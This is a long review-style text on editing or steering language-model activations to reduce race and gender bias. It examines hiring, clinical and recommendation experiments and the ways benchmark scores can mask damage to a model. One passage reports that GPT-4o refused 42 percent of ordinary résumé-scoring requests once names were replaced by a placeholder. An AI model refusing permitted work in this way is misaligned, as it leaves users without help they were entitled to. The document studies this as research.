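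In the résumé experiments, the edit also changed how many applicants the models accepted overall, a side effect that MMLU could not detect. With a simple prompt, the acceptance rate moved by at most 1.8 points. With a prompt that described an employer, it fell from 39.7 to 32.9 percent in Mistral and rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent in Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that is unlikely to explain all of the rise in Gemma-3 12B. The edit probably also made that model more lenient in general. The largest gap between groups in their summary of the results is 12 points. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been that large, raising every group to the rate of the most favoured one would have raised the average by about 12 points, not 13.5.

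One way to preserve more general ability is to edit fewer tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, steering for honesty and compassion instead of a social category. Adding the same vector to every token lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, even at settings chosen to keep the text coherent. Two selective methods, which steered a token only if its projection fell below a threshold, preserved the scores better.

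In the one clear failure of the selective methods, steering Llama towards honesty lowered its scores. Tokens from ordinary test questions had projections near or below the threshold, so the method moved them too. A selective edit for gender could fail in the same way if text unrelated to gender lay on the side that the edit corrects.

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) reports that steering reduced gender bias without degrading the models' general capabilities. The weight this result deserves depends on which capabilities the researchers tested.

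### How damage can pass for fairness

A damaged model can score as fairer than an intact one. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) explains this with StereoSet's stereotype score, for which the ideal is 50 percent. A model that chose at random between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped completions would average that score, although it would be a bad language model.

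Partial damage also moves the score towards 50. If an edit makes a fraction *d* of a model's choices random and leaves the rest alone, a stereotype score of *s* becomes

(1 − *d*)*s* + 50*d*

A model that starts at 70 and makes half its choices at random scores 60. A model that has really become less stereotyped could get the same score.

Meade and colleagues tested five debiasing methods on four models from 2018 and 2019. One method, SentenceDebias, removes the directions that separate sentences about men from sentences about women. In GPT-2, it lowered the stereotype score for gender from 62.7 to 56.1, the best result of the five. But it also raised the model's *perplexity* on Wikipedia text from 30 to 65. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. At 65, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 65 equally likely tokens. INLP, another of the five methods, raised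 perplexity to 43 and lowered the stereotype score only to 60.2.

Most of the edited models did about as well as the originals after Meade and colleagues trained them further on language-understanding tasks. They suggest that the extra training helped the models relearn what the edit had removed. An edited chatbot used without further training would not get this benefit.

StereoSet has a partial safeguard, the completion that is unrelated to the rest of the sentence. The language modelling score, *l*, is the percentage of examples on which a model prefers a meaningful completion to the unrelated one. A combined score, called ICAT, is

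*l* × min(*s*, 100 − *s*) / 50

An ideal model has *l* = 100 and *s* = 50, so it scores 100. A model that chooses at random has *l* = 50 and *s* = 50, so it scores 50.

ICAT detects a model that answers at random, but it can miss less obvious damage. SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's language modelling score only from 91.0 to 87.4, but it doubled the model's perplexity. By Meade and colleagues' figures, the model's ICAT would still rise from about 68 to 77.

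*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) used ICAT to compare several debiasing techniques. Edits aimed at stereotypes about race lowered ICAT for race by 1.70 points on average, and edits aimed at professions lowered it for professions by 3.16. The paper describes this as harm to the models' core linguistic abilities. But ICAT also falls when the stereotype score moves away from 50, so researchers have to report the language modeling score and the stereotype score separately to show what caused the drop.

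BBQ can be misleading in a different way, because it lets a model answer that it cannot tell. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models chose this answer very often on BBQ but showed stereotyped leanings on UnQover, a test that does not allow abstaining. To guard against this, BBQ includes questions whose text contains the answer, which a model that always abstains gets wrong. A lower bias score on BBQ is therefore convincing only if accuracy on those questions does not fall.

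A score can also improve because the edit changed the wrong answers. Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a workshop paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. They use *intervention fidelity* to mean how closely an edit's effects on a model match the intended ones, and they warn that aggregate scores can hide a lack of it.

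A model's stereotype score can reach the ideal 50 percent even if the model gives as many stereotyped answers as before. Suppose a model gives 50 stereotyped, 30 anti-stereotyped and 20 unrelated answers out of 100. The score ignores unrelated answers, so it is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent. If an edit turns ten stereotyped answers into anti-stereotyped ones, the model gives 40 of each and scores 50 percent. If an edit instead turns all 20 unrelated answers into anti-stereotyped ones, the model gives 50 of each and also scores 50 percent. Counting each kind of answer separately would show the difference between the two edits.

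Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning entangles unrelated behaviours in the activations and that this makes steering less precise. The chatbots people use are fine-tuned, so a method that works on a pretrained model may need testing again on the version a company intends to deploy.

Newer evaluations test directly for such side effects. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) separates *efficacy*, whether steering changes the intended property, from *specificity*, whether it changes only that property. It checks whether a steered model keeps its unrelated abilities, still refuses harmful requests and remains safe when someone tries to trick it. *SteeringControl* (2025) steers one behaviour and measures the effects on a range of others.

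### What MMLU cannot detect

A model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice test and still write badly. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) point out that MMLU mainly tests factual knowledge and that its format cannot show changes in how a model writes. They tested steering on four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. In one task they steered the models to write about a given concept, such as carrots, and in the other they steered them away from toxic language. A larger model then rated the texts for fluency, and its ratings largely agreed with those of human readers.

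When steering succeeded in introducing a concept, the pretrained models became much less fluent. One kept repeating the sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." The instruction-tuned models stayed fluent, but mainly because steering hardly worked on them, though it did make them somewhat less toxic.

Perplexity did not reveal the problem either. Macocco and colleagues measured perplexity by having a separate model predict the steered model's text, and found no correlation with fluency, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Meade and colleagues avoided this difficulty by measuring how well the edited model itself predicted human-written text. A model that had started repeating itself would predict that text poorly.

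A much simpler measure, the *type-token ratio*, worked better. It divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. The carrot sentence has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6. Repeating the sentence ten times gives 100 words but only six different ones, so the ratio drops to 0.06. Across the models and methods, the ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Macocco and colleagues caution that it may not detect damage subtler than outright repetition.

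Steering can cause problems that appear in long conversations but not in short answers. Herbster and colleagues had a steered copy of a model talk to an unsteered copy for up to ten turns. All their steering methods maintained the intended trait, either honesty or compassion. But when they added the same vector to every token, the model repeated itself more, both within and between turns, and in the compassion conversations its text became less coherent as the conversation went on. In the honesty conversations, the model steered with their most selective method repeated itself about as much as the unsteered model.

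These experiments don't establish how well a model writes after an edit to race or gender. The midpoint edit doesn't add a new concept to the text, so it may be less likely to cause repetition. But Karvonen and Marks mainly judged it by multiple-choice questions and yes-or-no hiring decisions, which don't show whether the edited model can still write a clear rejection letter or summarise a long résumé accurately. A developer who plans to use the model for such work would need to compare longer texts it writes before and after the edit.

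### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every possible edit this way takes a lot of compute, especially when a sparse autoencoder has thousands of features. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asked whether measurements that need little compute could identify the features most likely to cause side effects before any steering is done.

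Duan steered 300 features in each of four models by adding each feature's direction to the activation of the last token in a variety of texts. *Stability* was whether this changed the next-token scores consistently across texts. *Collateral spread* was how many features later in the model changed, relative to the size of the effect on the scores. Duan then trained a statistical model to predict both measures from information available before steering, including how close a feature's direction was to those of other features, how often the feature was active alongside them, and how strongly it affected the scores for possible next tokens.

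Using directions makes sense because a small change to the activation has a roughly linear effect on later features. If *g* is the gradient of a later feature (the direction in which its value rises fastest) and the edit adds α*d* to the activation, the feature changes by about α(*g*·*d*). If *d* overlaps with the gradients of many later features, the edit changes many of them at once.

Duan tested the predictions by using them to rank features that the statistical model had not seen, then steering with the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features on new texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked features had about 26 percent less collateral spread than the bottom-ranked ones, but they were not significantly more stable. In GPT-2-small, they were better on both measures. In Pythia-70M, a small open research model, they were better only on stability, and in Gemma-2-2B they had just 4 percent less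 collateral spread.

The best single predictor also differed between models. In GPT-2-small, it was how crowded a feature's direction was. For collateral spread in Llama, it was the feature's direct effect on next-token scores. When Duan switched to a larger autoencoder for the same Llama model, the benefit shifted from predicting collateral spread to predicting stability. A developer would therefore have to refit the predictions for each model and autoencoder.

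Duan sampled features of all kinds, not just gender, race or religion, and counted changes in other features rather than lost abilities. A feature that changes few others could still affect one that arithmetic depends on. The predictions could help a developer choose which of several gender features to try first, but the developer would still have to test the edited model on its intended tasks.

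## Whether decisions about people become fairer

Most edits to race or gender inside a model are meant to change how it treats people. Researchers have tested such edits in hiring, medicine and recommendations, with very different results. One edit nearly closed the gaps between groups of job applicants. Another worked on invented patients but did almost nothing when the model was given hospital notes. A third made a model's film and book recommendations for men and women less alike.

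### Résumés for IT jobs

In a 2025 hiring experiment, Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and gave each one a name and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman. They then asked a model whether to interview the applicant. Because the rest of the résumé stayed the same, any systematic difference in the answers had to come from those signals.

Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned against either discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups or favouring them. When the prompt contained little else, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates under 2 percentage points in the four open models. Earlier studies had found the same and concluded that a good prompt could solve the problem.

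Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants over white ones by 6 to 9 points. Across the models and prompts, the gaps reached about 12 points. Every gap the added details produced favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men.

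The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted everything about diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, so the page's language about people from all backgrounds probably doesn't explain the gap's direction. The gap also appeared with a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer who tested one prompt would therefore learn little about a slightly different one.

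Reading the models' reasoning did not help either. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason for any decision. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 points more often in one setting. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the applicant's name and pronouns. It gave opposite decisions on one IT specialist with a military background, with explanations that would each seem reasonable on their own. It offered the applicant an interview under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of experience and a record of leadership, but rejected the same applicant under the name Todd Baker, citing an outdated résumé format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

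In the four open models, which have 12 to 27 billion parameters, the midpoint edit for race and gender reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. The reductions held with different companies and with the strict selection rule, without any adjustment to the prompt.

The edit also worked when the résumé did not state the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni technology network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or one where most students are white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit mostly removed the difference.

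A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. But they built the edit from short texts about people's race and gender, none of them résumés. So if an edit for race closes a gap between colleges, the model was probably inferring race from the college.

The experiment covers only one occupation, two racial groups and two genders, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description. It is still the strongest evidence that an edit can make a model's decisions more even in a realistic task.

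*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that the direction of racial gaps in hiring decisions depends on a model's age. It tested 14 models, the largest with 397 billion parameters, on 24,024 pairs of applications for real job advertisements. The applications in each pair differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. In a field experiment from 2022, large American companies had favoured such names by 1.6 points. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

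Gao and colleagues did not test any edits, but their results are relevant to choosing one. An edit that pushed every decision in favour of Black applicants would have reduced the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo and widened it in many later models. The midpoint edit doesn't require knowing which group the model favours.

### How a model can score perfectly by rejecting everyone

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested race edits on two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using invented university and job applicants. Each university applicant had a grade average, a number of clubs, a number of strong recommendation letters and a name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or white Americans.

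Their bias score measures how much a model's decisions vary when the same qualifications appear under names from all four groups. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions on each profile (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A model scores 0 if its decisions never depend on race, and 50 if it always accepts two groups and rejects the other two.

Nguyen and Tan found their race representation by training a search for a set of dimensions they could swap between applicants, rather than by subtracting one group's average from another's. Moving those dimensions from one applicant's activation into another's was meant to change the model's decision in the same way as swapping the applicants' names. For Gemma, the best results came from 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. In new admissions cases, swapping these dimensions gave the same decision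 as swapping the names up to 85 percent of the time.

To remove the bias, they replaced that part of every applicant's activation with its average over applicants of all races. They also tried deleting it. The table shows what happened to Gemma's admissions decisions, with acceptance rates in percent:

| Change | Bias score | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
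| Race part averaged | 5.8 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| Race part deleted | 2.6 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
| 500 random dimensions deleted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt rejecting affirmative action | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In admissions, averaging cut Gemma's bias score by more than half, but it left white applicants with the lowest acceptance rate instead of the highest. Deleting the race part worked even better. In the hiring task, deletion made Gemma reject everyone, while averaging cut the score by 38 percent. Llama was harder to correct. Averaging reduced its bias in admissions by 32 percent, and no edit succeeded in hiring.

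Deleting random dimensions or adding a prompt that said the university did not support affirmative action gave a perfect bias score, because the model then rejected every applicant. Nguyen and Tan therefore report the change in the acceptance rate alongside the bias score. Telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion made its admissions decisions more biased, raising the score from 13.5 to 19.6, and lowered the acceptance rate by 25 points. With several of the prompts, Llama accepted nearly everyone.

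The averaging edit carried over from admissions to hiring, where it reduced the score from 7.3 to 2.7, but it failed when the applicant's details appeared as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The score still fell, from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because the acceptance rate dropped from 41 to 4 percent, which left little room for the groups' rates to differ in absolute terms. Black applicants were now about four times as likely as Asian applicants to be accepted, at 5.25 against 1.25 percent.

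Karvonen and Marks got better results from directions they had found in quite different texts. This could be because their models were larger, or because they edited every token at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer.

### Invented patients and hospital notes

A patient's race is sometimes medically relevant, so an edit should block the model's use of race only when it is irrelevant. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried to do this with sparse autoencoder features in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

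They trained a probe to tell from these features whether a hospital discharge summary was about a Black or a white patient, although only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most useful feature was one for African-American identity. It responded to "Black" and "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

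When Ahsan and Wallace amplified the feature and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying features for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. As in the hiring experiment, race never appeared as a reason in the models' explanations.

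Ahsan and Wallace then asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, 500 times for each condition. The table shows the percentage of these patients who were Black, first with no change, then with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and finally with the feature switched off:

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88 | 64 | 46 |
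| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85 | 71 | 52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99 | 84 | 73 |

Switching off the feature lowered the share of Black patients more than the instruction did in all three cases. Ahsan and Wallace count a lower share as better, which is reasonable when the starting point is 99 percent, but they do not say what the share should be. Fibroids are more common among Black women, so a set of training cases for medical students should perhaps have a higher share of Black patients than the general population does. The edit reduced the exaggeration, but the results don't show whether the new shares are accurate.

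The next tests were closer to clinical work. Ahsan and Wallace took summaries of real hospital stays, described the patient as either African-American or white, and asked a model whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. They also used written scenarios about patients in pain, all of whom should have received medication. They tested both models on the pain scenarios and one model on each condition, for five tests in all.

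Bias here is the difference in the log odds of "yes" against "no" between the two versions of a case. For fibroids the difference was 0.51. If the model gave a white patient a 50 percent chance of "yes", a difference of that size would raise the chance to about 62 percent for the same patient described as Black. In the other four tests the difference was between 0.15 and 0.20 in size. The smaller model was more likely to give pain medication to Black patients than to white patients, and the larger model was less likely to.

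This time Ahsan and Wallace switched off every feature they had identified as being about race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. In three of the five tests, this did not change the difference. It reduced the difference by 0.05 for fibroids and by 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, which left most of the bias in place. Switching off features in five layers at once worked no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on the patient's race reduced the difference in four of the five tests. In the cocaine test, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

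This kind of edit is easier when the model invents a patient, because the model has to choose a race for a given condition, and one feature may carry much of that link. A hospital note contains hundreds of tokens about the patient's health, and Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in such notes race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. If a feature for a disease also carries information about race, switching it off could make the diagnosis less accurate, but leaving it on could preserve the bias.

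### Films, books and games

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (*Fair on the Surface?*, 2026) studied models that recommend films, books and video games. They gave a model a user's past favourites and asked for ten more titles, once with the sentence "The user is a woman" and once with "The user is a man". They wrote similar pairs of prompts for race and age. For each pair, they compared the two lists and the activations behind them. The more the lists differ, the higher the score, and differences among the top titles count most.

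In three experiments on gender, they removed the gender direction from the five layers where it was strongest, by setting its projection to zero while the model read the prompt:

| Model and task | Difference in activations | Difference in lists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.38 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.40 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.36 → 0.76 |

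The activations for men and women became more alike in every experiment, by a factor of almost eight in the largest model. But the lists became more different, and in Qwen3-32B the difference more than doubled. Someone who checked only the activations would have concluded that the edit had worked.

Lu and colleagues see a conflict between fairness inside the model and fairness in its output. Another possible explanation is that their edit damaged the models. Zeroing a direction made the Gemma-3 models in the hiring study unusable, and a damaged model might react more strongly to any small change in the prompt. Removing a random direction as a control, or trying the midpoint edit, would help separate these explanations. It would also help to know whether the edited models still recommended titles that suited the user, which Lu and colleagues reported only for the original models.

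Lu and colleagues also give results for race and age, but these are estimates. For those rows, they assumed that the edit would reduce the difference in activations by the same factor as in Qwen3-32B. They also recommend prompting over editing for making the lists more alike, on the basis of a reduction of about 5 percent. That number is an assumption in the estimated rows, and probably also in the rows labelled as measured, since they show exactly the same reduction. The measured evidence on editing therefore covers only gender in two Qwen models.

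Claims that an edit has made a model fairer internally also depend heavily on which tokens the researchers compare. In Llama-8B, Lu and colleagues found a difference of 0.04 between activations for men and women when they looked only at the words that stated the user's gender. The difference was nearly 900 times smaller when they averaged over the whole prompt.

### Hiding the category instead

An employer who wants a model to ignore gender can remove the applicant's name before the model sees it, without needing access to the model's internals. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared removing names with telling the model to ignore gender. They took 60 real, anonymised American résumés from a public dataset and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert them to the standard Japanese format. They then paired each résumé with 12 male and 12 female names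 and had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, score the applicants from 1 to 10.

The same résumé scored about 0.16 points higher with a woman's name. The instruction made no significant difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap, as expected, since only the name differed between the two versions. The models gave different scores to identical prompts 17 percent of the time, so some of the variation in such experiments is noise.

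GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42 percent of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name. Removing names also leaves other clues in place. Hoffstedde and colleagues point to research in which hobbies and languages led to bias on anonymised résumés. Karvonen and Marks's college test also used anonymised résumés, so it shows what an edit to the model can add after names are removed.

Prompts that tell a model to ignore race or gender have another weakness. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared a model's answers with those it gives when it isn't told the person's race or gender. They wrote 65 scenarios about decisions such as approving a loan or a promotion. Each had eight versions that stated the person's race and gender and one that left both out.

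The table shows the average distance between a model's answers to the full versions and its answer to the blind version, in log odds of "yes" against "no". A distance of 1.34 means the odds differ by a factor of almost four.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
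| Consider only a redacted copy | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, which the models gave without knowing a person's race or gender. The instruction to consider only a redacted copy removed all significant differences between groups, so it passed the usual test. But it also made GPT-4.1 more likely to say "yes" in general and Qwen less likely, so many people would have received a different answer from their blind one.

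Christian and Mazor's solution, *self-blinding*, lets the model send a redacted version of the question to a fresh copy of itself. When the researchers supplied a correctly redacted question and the copy's answer, both models usually adopted that answer. The significant differences between groups disappeared, and the models' answers were closer to the blind ones than when they received no instruction.

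The models were less reliable when they did the redacting themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, they consulted a copy in no more than 30 percent of cases. When they did, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in its request a third of the time, and Qwen did so more than three-quarters of the time. A company could avoid this problem by redacting with separate software. The method works with commercial models that customers cannot edit, but it requires extra computation. The copy can also still infer race from the name of a college left in the redacted text.

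Christian and Mazor's comparison would also be a good test of an edit. For Gemma-3 12B, comparing the edited model's decisions with those the original model makes on résumés without names would show how much of the rise in its acceptance rate came from removing bias.

### What a smaller gap leaves open

A gap in interview rates is a net figure, so decisions that favour different groups can cancel out. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs (15 percent of the total). It chose the applicant with the Black-sounding name in about 2,183 of them and the one with the white-sounding name in about 1,460. The difference of 723 pairs is the reported 3-point gap. An edit that evened out the two counts would reduce the gap to zero, but changing the name would still change the outcome in 15 percent of pairs. Nguyen and Tan's bias score avoids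 this problem because it measures the differences within each profile before averaging.

Some of those changed answers may have little to do with race. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested four models that rank résumés by how well they match a job advertisement. When they changed the name on a top-five résumé to one from a different racial or gender group, it fell out of the top five almost half the time. But the rankings were sometimes just as sensitive when they used a different name from the same group, added ten small typing errors, or replaced line breaks with spaces. Editing a model for race would not fix its sensitivity to these other changes. To find out how much of a gap is due to race, researchers need to compare it with the effect of changes that should not matter.

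A smaller gap also doesn't show that the model chooses the right people. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for a job, and 20 in each group are well qualified. A model that selects those 40 people for interviews has no gap, but neither does one that picks 20 from each group at random, and on average only 8 of its 40 picks will be well qualified.

Models differ in how much qualifications affect their hiring decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that decisions by Gemma models are sensitive to a candidate's expertise, while Llama models rely on other attributes. The paper pairs the same job with a relevant résumé and one from a different profession. Researchers could use such pairs to check whether an edited model still prefers the relevant résumé. Karvonen and Marks's résumés don't come with data on who would have done the job well, so their experiment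 can't show whether the edit improved the choice of candidates.

A model that treats people equally in one decision may not do so in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested rated women as more qualified and more hirable than men but recommended lower pay for them. An employer who corrected only the interview rate could remove women's advantage at that stage and still have a model that recommends paying them less. A test of an edit should therefore cover every decision the model will influence.

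In medicine, equal answers are the right goal only when race is irrelevant to the question. Ahsan and Wallace chose not to equalize the models' rate of "yes" answers for Black and white patients, because doing so could lead a model to ignore clinical facts associated with race. Even when race is irrelevant, equal answers can be wrong for everyone. Every patient in their pain scenarios needed medication, so a model that recommended it for none of them would show no racial gap but leave them all in pain. Researchers can therefore also report how many patients in each group would get the medication they need.

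## Whether an edit carries over to other situations and other groups

An edit that makes a model fairer in one task may do little in another, and an edit aimed at one category, such as gender, may change how the model treats another, such as religion. Both problems matter for a general-purpose model because people will ask it about far more situations and groups than its editors can test.

### From pianos to tax preparation

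In a 2025 experiment, Ma and colleagues tested how far an edit carries over by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct advise buyers what to offer a named seller. They tried 30 products and kept the ten with the largest gaps between Black-associated and white-associated names, including a car, a piano and a chair. They ran each prompt 100 times for each of 64 names.

A gap of $50 means more for a chair than for a car, so they used the standardised mean difference:

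(average for Black-associated names − average for white-associated names) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much the offers vary within each group. Before any edit, the average difference was −0.59 standard deviations. If offers for a car had a standard deviation of $1,000, the model would suggest paying a seller with a Black-associated name $590 less on average.

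Ma and colleagues then switched off neurons that mattered more for the Black-associated names, choosing them in three ways. The first edit used neurons found on the same prompt. The second used only neurons that turned up for all nine of the other products. The third used neurons that turned up in all nine prompts from other settings, such as the hourly cost of tax preparation, the hours to set aside for skiing or the share of income to save for private school. They repeated the experiment with attention heads:

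| Source of the edit | Neurons | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Same prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Other settings | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Editing neurons found using other products removed about two-thirds of the gap, and editing neurons found in other settings removed a little over a third. Editing attention heads found in other settings removed almost none of it. In every case, at least 98 percent of the answers stayed within the unedited model's price range.

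This decline may be partly because the second and third edits switched off fewer neurons than the first, since a neuron had to appear on nine lists to qualify for either. Comparing edits that switch off the same number of neurons would show how much of the decline is due to the change of setting.

The lists of selected neurons give more direct evidence. Only 12 to 16 percent of the neurons selected for a prompt from another setting were also on the list for a given product. The overlap was highest for services and lowest for activities such as bird watching. Each list contains at least 5 percent of all neurons, so two unrelated lists would overlap by at least 5 percent. The real overlap is therefore no more than about three times the overlap expected by chance.

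Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each setting. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that models reuse some of the units that represent race across tasks. Ma and colleagues use their conclusion to argue for holding deployers liable.

### Why the hiring edit carried over

The midpoint edit of Karvonen and Marks did much better, closing most of the gaps on real résumés even though they had built it from short synthetic texts. One likely reason is that they found the directions that separate texts about Black people from texts about white people, so their edit removes the race signal itself, whatever the model would have used it for. Ma and colleagues looked for neurons that contribute to a particular answer, and a neuron that affects the price of Jamal's piano may have no role in a question about skiing.

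The texts also differed in variety. The synthetic dataset behind the hiring edit covers many kinds of decision, including hiring and credit, so the résumé test was closer to that dataset than it first seems. Like Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan looked for race itself, but within one task at a time. Their edit carried over from admissions to hiring, but it could fail when they changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race outright. So the variety of the source texts probably matters as well as the choice of target.

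Model size could also be a factor, since the hiring edit was applied to models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Applying the midpoint edit to Ma and colleagues' price prompts in Llama-3-8B would help separate these explanations.

An edit also has to work across the different ways a text can signal a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 prompts with different cues and found that its average salary figure ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 across eight conditions. Repeated runs of the same condition had a standard deviation of at most $676, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the range. Karvonen and Marks's college test covers one cue besides names and pronouns, but dialect, hobbies and religious dress remain untested.

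An edit can also appear to carry over when it doesn't. *CogBias* (2026) found directions for four families of cognitive bias, which are errors of judgement rather than prejudices about groups. Steering with a direction from one family also lowered the bias scores for the others. But control directions at right angles to the learned ones worked about as well, so the improvement may have come from disturbing the model in general. A claim that an edit for gender also reduces racial bias needs the same control.

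The paper also reports an average cosine of 0.010 between the directions in Llama and those in Qwen, which makes them nearly perpendicular (a cosine of 0 means perpendicular, and 1 means the directions coincide). This is unsurprising, because training gives each model's activations their own arbitrary coordinates. A developer must therefore find the directions again for each new model.

### How editing one category changes another

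*Spillover* occurs when an edit aimed at one category changes how a model treats another. For example, editing a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised Claude 3 Sonnet's age bias. The simplest cause is that the model's directions for the two categories overlap.

Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) and the race direction is (0.5, 0.87). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.5. An activation equal to the race direction has a projection of 1 onto that direction. Removing gender sets the activation's first entry to zero and leaves (0, 0.87). Its projection onto the race direction is now 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.75, so the gender edit has removed a quarter of the race signal. In general, the fraction lost is the square of the cosine, so it is 1 percent for a cosine of 0.1 and 81 percent for a cosine of 0.9.

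Steering leaks in proportion to the cosine itself. Adding one unit of the gender direction moves the projection onto the race direction by 0.5.

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, worked out the general case for steering. They put the dot products of every pair of directions into a table, the Gram matrix G. If w lists the desired movement along each direction, adding the directions in those amounts produces movements of Gw. Adding them in the amounts G⁻¹w produces exactly w, because G and its inverse cancel.

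In the example, moving one unit along gender and none along race means adding 1.33 units of the gender direction and subtracting 0.67 units of the race direction. The projection onto gender then changes by 1.33 − 0.5 × 0.67, or 1, and the projection onto race changes by 0.5 × 1.33 − 0.67, or 0. The correction makes the push about 15 percent longer. If the cosine were 0.85, the push would be 90 percent longer. Long pushes are more likely to damage the model in general.

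Pan and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with four values that come up in debates about climate policy, such as social justice and duties to future generations. Judges compared steered answers with unsteered ones. Without the correction, they found that the steered answers put more emphasis on the intended value in 55.2 percent of comparisons and on the other values in 49.4 percent. With the correction, the figures were 56.8 and 42.9 percent. Pan and colleagues measure precision as the gap between these two percentages, which rose from 5.9 to 14.0 points with the correction.

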